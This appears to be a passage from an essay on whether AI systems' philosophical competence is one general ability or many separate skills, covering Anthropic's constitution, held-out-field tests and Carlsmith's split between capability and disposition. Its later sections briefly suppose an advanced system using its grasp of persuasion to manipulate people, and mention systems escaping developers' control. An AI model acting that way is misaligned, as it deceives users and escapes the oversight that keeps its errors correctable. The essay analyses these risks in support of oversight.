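would remain. People could guard against this by checking the later generations themselves, but those are the generations whose work they would find hardest to follow. Bentham's Bulldog suggests training several different systems and trusting them only where they agree. But systems that learned from much the same text may also share its mistakes.

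Unlike Shulman's plan, the ladder could work even if philosophers have only separate skills, but the developer would need a separate ladder for each skill, with competent human graders at the bottom. If there is a general capacity, one ladder might be enough, provided that training in the graded field strengthened it.

### Judgment and rules

Anthropic has published a long description of the character it wants its Claude models to have. Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues (2026), in *Claude's Constitution*, distinguish two ways of guiding a model's behaviour. A developer can give it clear rules, or can cultivate good values and judgment for it to apply to each situation. They generally prefer judgment. This was a change of approach, since according to Fortune (2026), Anthropic had previously trained its models to follow a simple list of principles, such as choosing the least racist or sexist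 response. (Shulman's plan builds on that earlier method, although his rules concern reasoning and not manners.)

The constitution acknowledges that rules make a system's behaviour more predictable, make violations easier to spot, and make it harder for people to talk the system into behaving badly. Askell and colleagues therefore keep a few absolute prohibitions for cases where mistakes would be very harmful. Elsewhere they fear that rules will fail in situations nobody anticipated, so they try to explain the reasons for any rule they want Claude to follow.

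Askell and colleagues believe that training a model in even quite narrow behaviour often has broad effects on its idea of what sort of entity it is. For example, a developer might train it always to recommend professional help to people who discuss emotional topics, even when this isn't in their interest. The model might learn from this that it cares more about protecting itself than about helping people, and then behave accordingly elsewhere. They think that judgment, together with a few rules the model understands, tends to generalise better than unexplained rules.

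If they are right, narrow training has wide effects, but the effects in their example are on what a model cares about, not on how well it reasons. A self-protective attitude could easily spread from conversations about grief to ones about tax, even if skill at analysing trolley cases didn't transfer to other problems. The fraction t could therefore be large for attitudes and small for philosophical skill, so the example doesn't favour one general capacity over many separate skills.

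Anthropic's choice of judgment over rules is also separate from the choice between general training and concrete problems. Law schools cultivate judgment by having students analyse hundreds of individual cases, and a developer could train a model the same way. Lawfare describes Anthropic's constitution as a manifesto for virtue ethics, the tradition going back to Aristotle that starts from good character instead of rules or calculations. Aristotle thought that people acquire good character by practice. Someone who prefers judgment to rules can therefore accept that judgment has to come from concrete cases and still disagree with others about how many kinds of case a model needs.

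In its constitution, Anthropic says it wants Claude to make real decisions wisely, including when people disagree about morality. If philosophical skills are separate, a model trained this way could show excellent judgment in familiar situations, gain its users' reasonable trust, and then be confidently wrong about an unfamiliar question, such as what people owe to copies of a digital mind. A rigid rule would also fail there, but people might notice sooner because they could compare the model's behaviour with the rule.

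### Testing on fields left out of training

A participant in an online discussion about AI safety distinguished weak from strong philosophical competence. Weak competence is skill at complex factual questions whose answers nobody can yet check, where a clear framework helps people make better predictions. Strong competence covers every philosophical question, including those that no evidence seems to help answer, such as what moral claims mean. The participant expected AI systems to acquire weak competence before they became vastly more intelligent than humans, partly because researchers can test for it with questions whose answers they know and the system doesn't.

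Another participant objected that high-energy physics and the science of consciousness fit the definition of weak competence, and that a system could be superhuman at both yet still fail badly at predicting which of its actions people would consider terrible. The person who had drawn the distinction agreed that developers could surely make a system excellent in one field without making it competent in general. But they would expect a system to be good at "the general thing" if it was strong in both fields, and perhaps three more, without being trained in them. They added that they hadn't thought about this for long.

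Their reasoning is easy to put into numbers. Suppose a system has an 80% chance of doing well in an untrained field if it has a general capacity, and a 30% chance if it has only separate skills. Success in one untrained field then multiplies the odds of a general capacity by 0.8/0.3, or about 2.7. Success in five unrelated fields multiplies them by

(0.8/0.3)⁵ ≈ 135.

Success in a field the AI was trained on hardly changes the odds that philosophical competence is one general ability, because we would expect that success on either view. The five fields must also require different skills. If all of them depend on telling causes from signs, success in all five is little more evidence of a general ability than success in one.

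A developer could test this by training one copy of a model on problems from four fields, leaving another copy alone, and comparing both copies in all ten fields. If the trained copy scores 20 points higher in the four fields and 5 points higher in the six held-out fields, the estimate of t is 5/20 = 0.25. Repeating the comparison with other sets of four fields could show which fields help each other. A third copy, trained only on mathematics, would test the ordinary-reasoning view. If that view is correct, this copy should improve in the held-out fields about as much as the copies trained on philosophy.

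The developer should sort problems by the skills they seem to require as well as by field, because a puzzle about psychological twins may turn up in an ethics course. The developer should also choose the held-out fields in advance and not keep adjusting the training until scores in them improve, since that would in effect be training on those fields.

The main weakness of the test is that a developer can leave ethics out of the later training but not out of the text the model first learned from. Comparing two copies of the same model helps, because both learned from the same text. But training in epistemology may only make the trained copy better at using what it already learned about ethics. It would then improve in ethics without getting better at problems nobody has written about, and the estimate of t would be too high for those problems.

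Problems written after a model's training would not repeat its training text exactly, but they could still use familiar ideas. A more thorough solution is to train a model only on old text. Shulman raises a similar possibility for science, asking whether a system with the data available in 1900 could have predicted quantum mechanics. He warns that the model has to work out such answers for the first time, and that modern training text has "spoiled" them. In philosophy, a developer could train a model on text from before 1963 and ask it whether knowledge is justified true belief. Even that text would contain part of the answer, because in 1948 Bertrand Russell had already described a man looking at a stopped clock. There is also much less old text, so a model trained on it might fail for lack of general ability.

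Another limit Shulman mentions is that big discoveries are not independent of each other. If developers correct a model on quantum mechanics, they also change its predictions about nuclear weapons. Similarly, a model that learns Gettier's counterexample also learns that a definition philosophers accepted for centuries can be wrong, and may be less likely to accept the next such definition.

### Problems nobody has listed

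A held-out test can cover only the fields that somebody thought to list. In the discussion beneath *Some Thoughts on Metaphilosophy*, a commenter proposed building increasingly good models of philosophical reasoning and comparing them with each other and with human reasoning that the models had not been trained on. If the models kept agreeing as they improved, people could have more confidence in them. It would be enough for each model to judge the others' answers acceptable and not disastrous, even if the answers differed.

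Dai was replying to this proposal when he raised the possibility that models would fail on entire classes of problems that nobody knows to test for. An examiner in 1900 could not have included Newcomb's problem in a test, and would probably not have included anything like it. Dai considers the proposal much riskier than the two alternatives he prefers. One is to understand philosophy at least as well as people now understand mathematics and science. The other is to give a group of excellent thinkers a safe place to work with no time pressure, and let them decide when to hand over to some other process.

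Even without undiscovered problems, good results in ten fields would leave a lot of uncertainty about the rest. Suppose a developer picks ten fields at random from a very long list, and a system does well in all of them. A system that fails in 26% of the fields on the list would still pass all ten about 5% of the time (0.74¹⁰ ≈ 0.05), so a failure rate of about a quarter is only just implausible. Undiscovered problems are also not a random sample, since whatever made people overlook them may make models bad at them too.

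People may rely on an AI system that is bad at philosophy because its mistakes can be harder to notice than mistakes in maths. Somebody can point to the mistake in a wrong proof, but a persuasive bad argument about an unfamiliar moral question may not look wrong to anyone, especially if developers have trained the system to produce answers that people like.

If philosophical competence consists of many separate skills, developers have reason to limit what an AI system may decide by itself and to keep its decisions reversible, so that people can still correct errors they discover late.

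### Ability and inclination

A system that could do philosophy well might still not do it. Carlsmith, in *Building AIs that do human-like philosophy*, separates capability, which is being good at the sort of philosophy people would endorse on reflection, from disposition, which is being inclined to actually do it. He expects capability to come by default in sufficiently advanced systems, since a system that is better than people at everything will be better at this too. He considers disposition the main challenge. (Carlsmith was also a lead author of Anthropic's constitution.)

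Carlsmith's argument for capability is partly true by definition and concerns what happens eventually, so it is compatible with any of the three views. But if the skills are separate, systems might become excellent at programming and persuasion years before they are any good at ethics. He accepts that the timing could matter a great deal, because people may need philosophical help from earlier, weaker systems.

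Manipulation is his main example of a problem where disposition matters. People object to brainwashing, but they have no clear account of when emotional rhetoric becomes manipulative. An advanced system might be able to predict that a person will approve a plan described one way and reject the same plan described another way. It can't settle the matter by asking, because the way it asks will determine the answer. To act well, it needs to extend people's idea of manipulation to a situation they have never faced. A system that was very good at this but indifferent to the result could use the same understanding to manipulate people more effectively.

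Carlsmith also thinks disposition may be harder to check in ethics than in other subjects that lack quick feedback. Someone who wants to know whether a system makes honest long-range forecasts can at least grade its short-range ones. Ethics has no equivalent. People can observe that a moral consensus has formed, but they can't tell from that whether it is right.

He does not think every philosophical mistake is a disaster, since people make such mistakes constantly and usually recover. Nobody needs subtle philosophy to see that a system should not kill people or escape from its developers' control, so developers could first build systems that avoid these obvious wrongs and then use them to help with the harder philosophical work. He doubts that the problem of manipulation can wait that long, because the systems helping with this work will already be able to manipulate the people they help.

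His suggestions for training don't depend heavily on any one of the three views. He would collect examples of excellent philosophical reasoning, especially by people who had to apply a principle to a new situation in practice, and prioritize these over academic papers. He would also train systems in related abilities, such as mathematicians' logic, good forecasters' calibration and poets' sensitivity to language. He would then let systems reflect on their own principles in a controlled setting and observe what they conclude.

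Disposition also complicates the test with held-out fields. Training a system to be sure that it should serve people could discourage it from thinking carefully about whether any value is certain. It might then do well in decision theory and badly in the theory of value. A researcher would probably conclude that the two fields need separate skills, when the system had a general ability but had learned not to use it in one of them.

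The test measures how well a system handles problems labelled as philosophical, but in ordinary use nobody labels them. A researcher could measure the difference by hiding philosophical problems in everyday tasks, such as a request to write messages to stop elderly customers cancelling a subscription, and counting how often the system raises the issue unprompted. If it handled 90% of the labelled problems well but raised only 20% of the hidden ones, it either missed or ignored the rest. The researcher could then ask it whether the task raised any ethical questions. If it identified them immediately, more practice at solving philosophical problems would probably not help.
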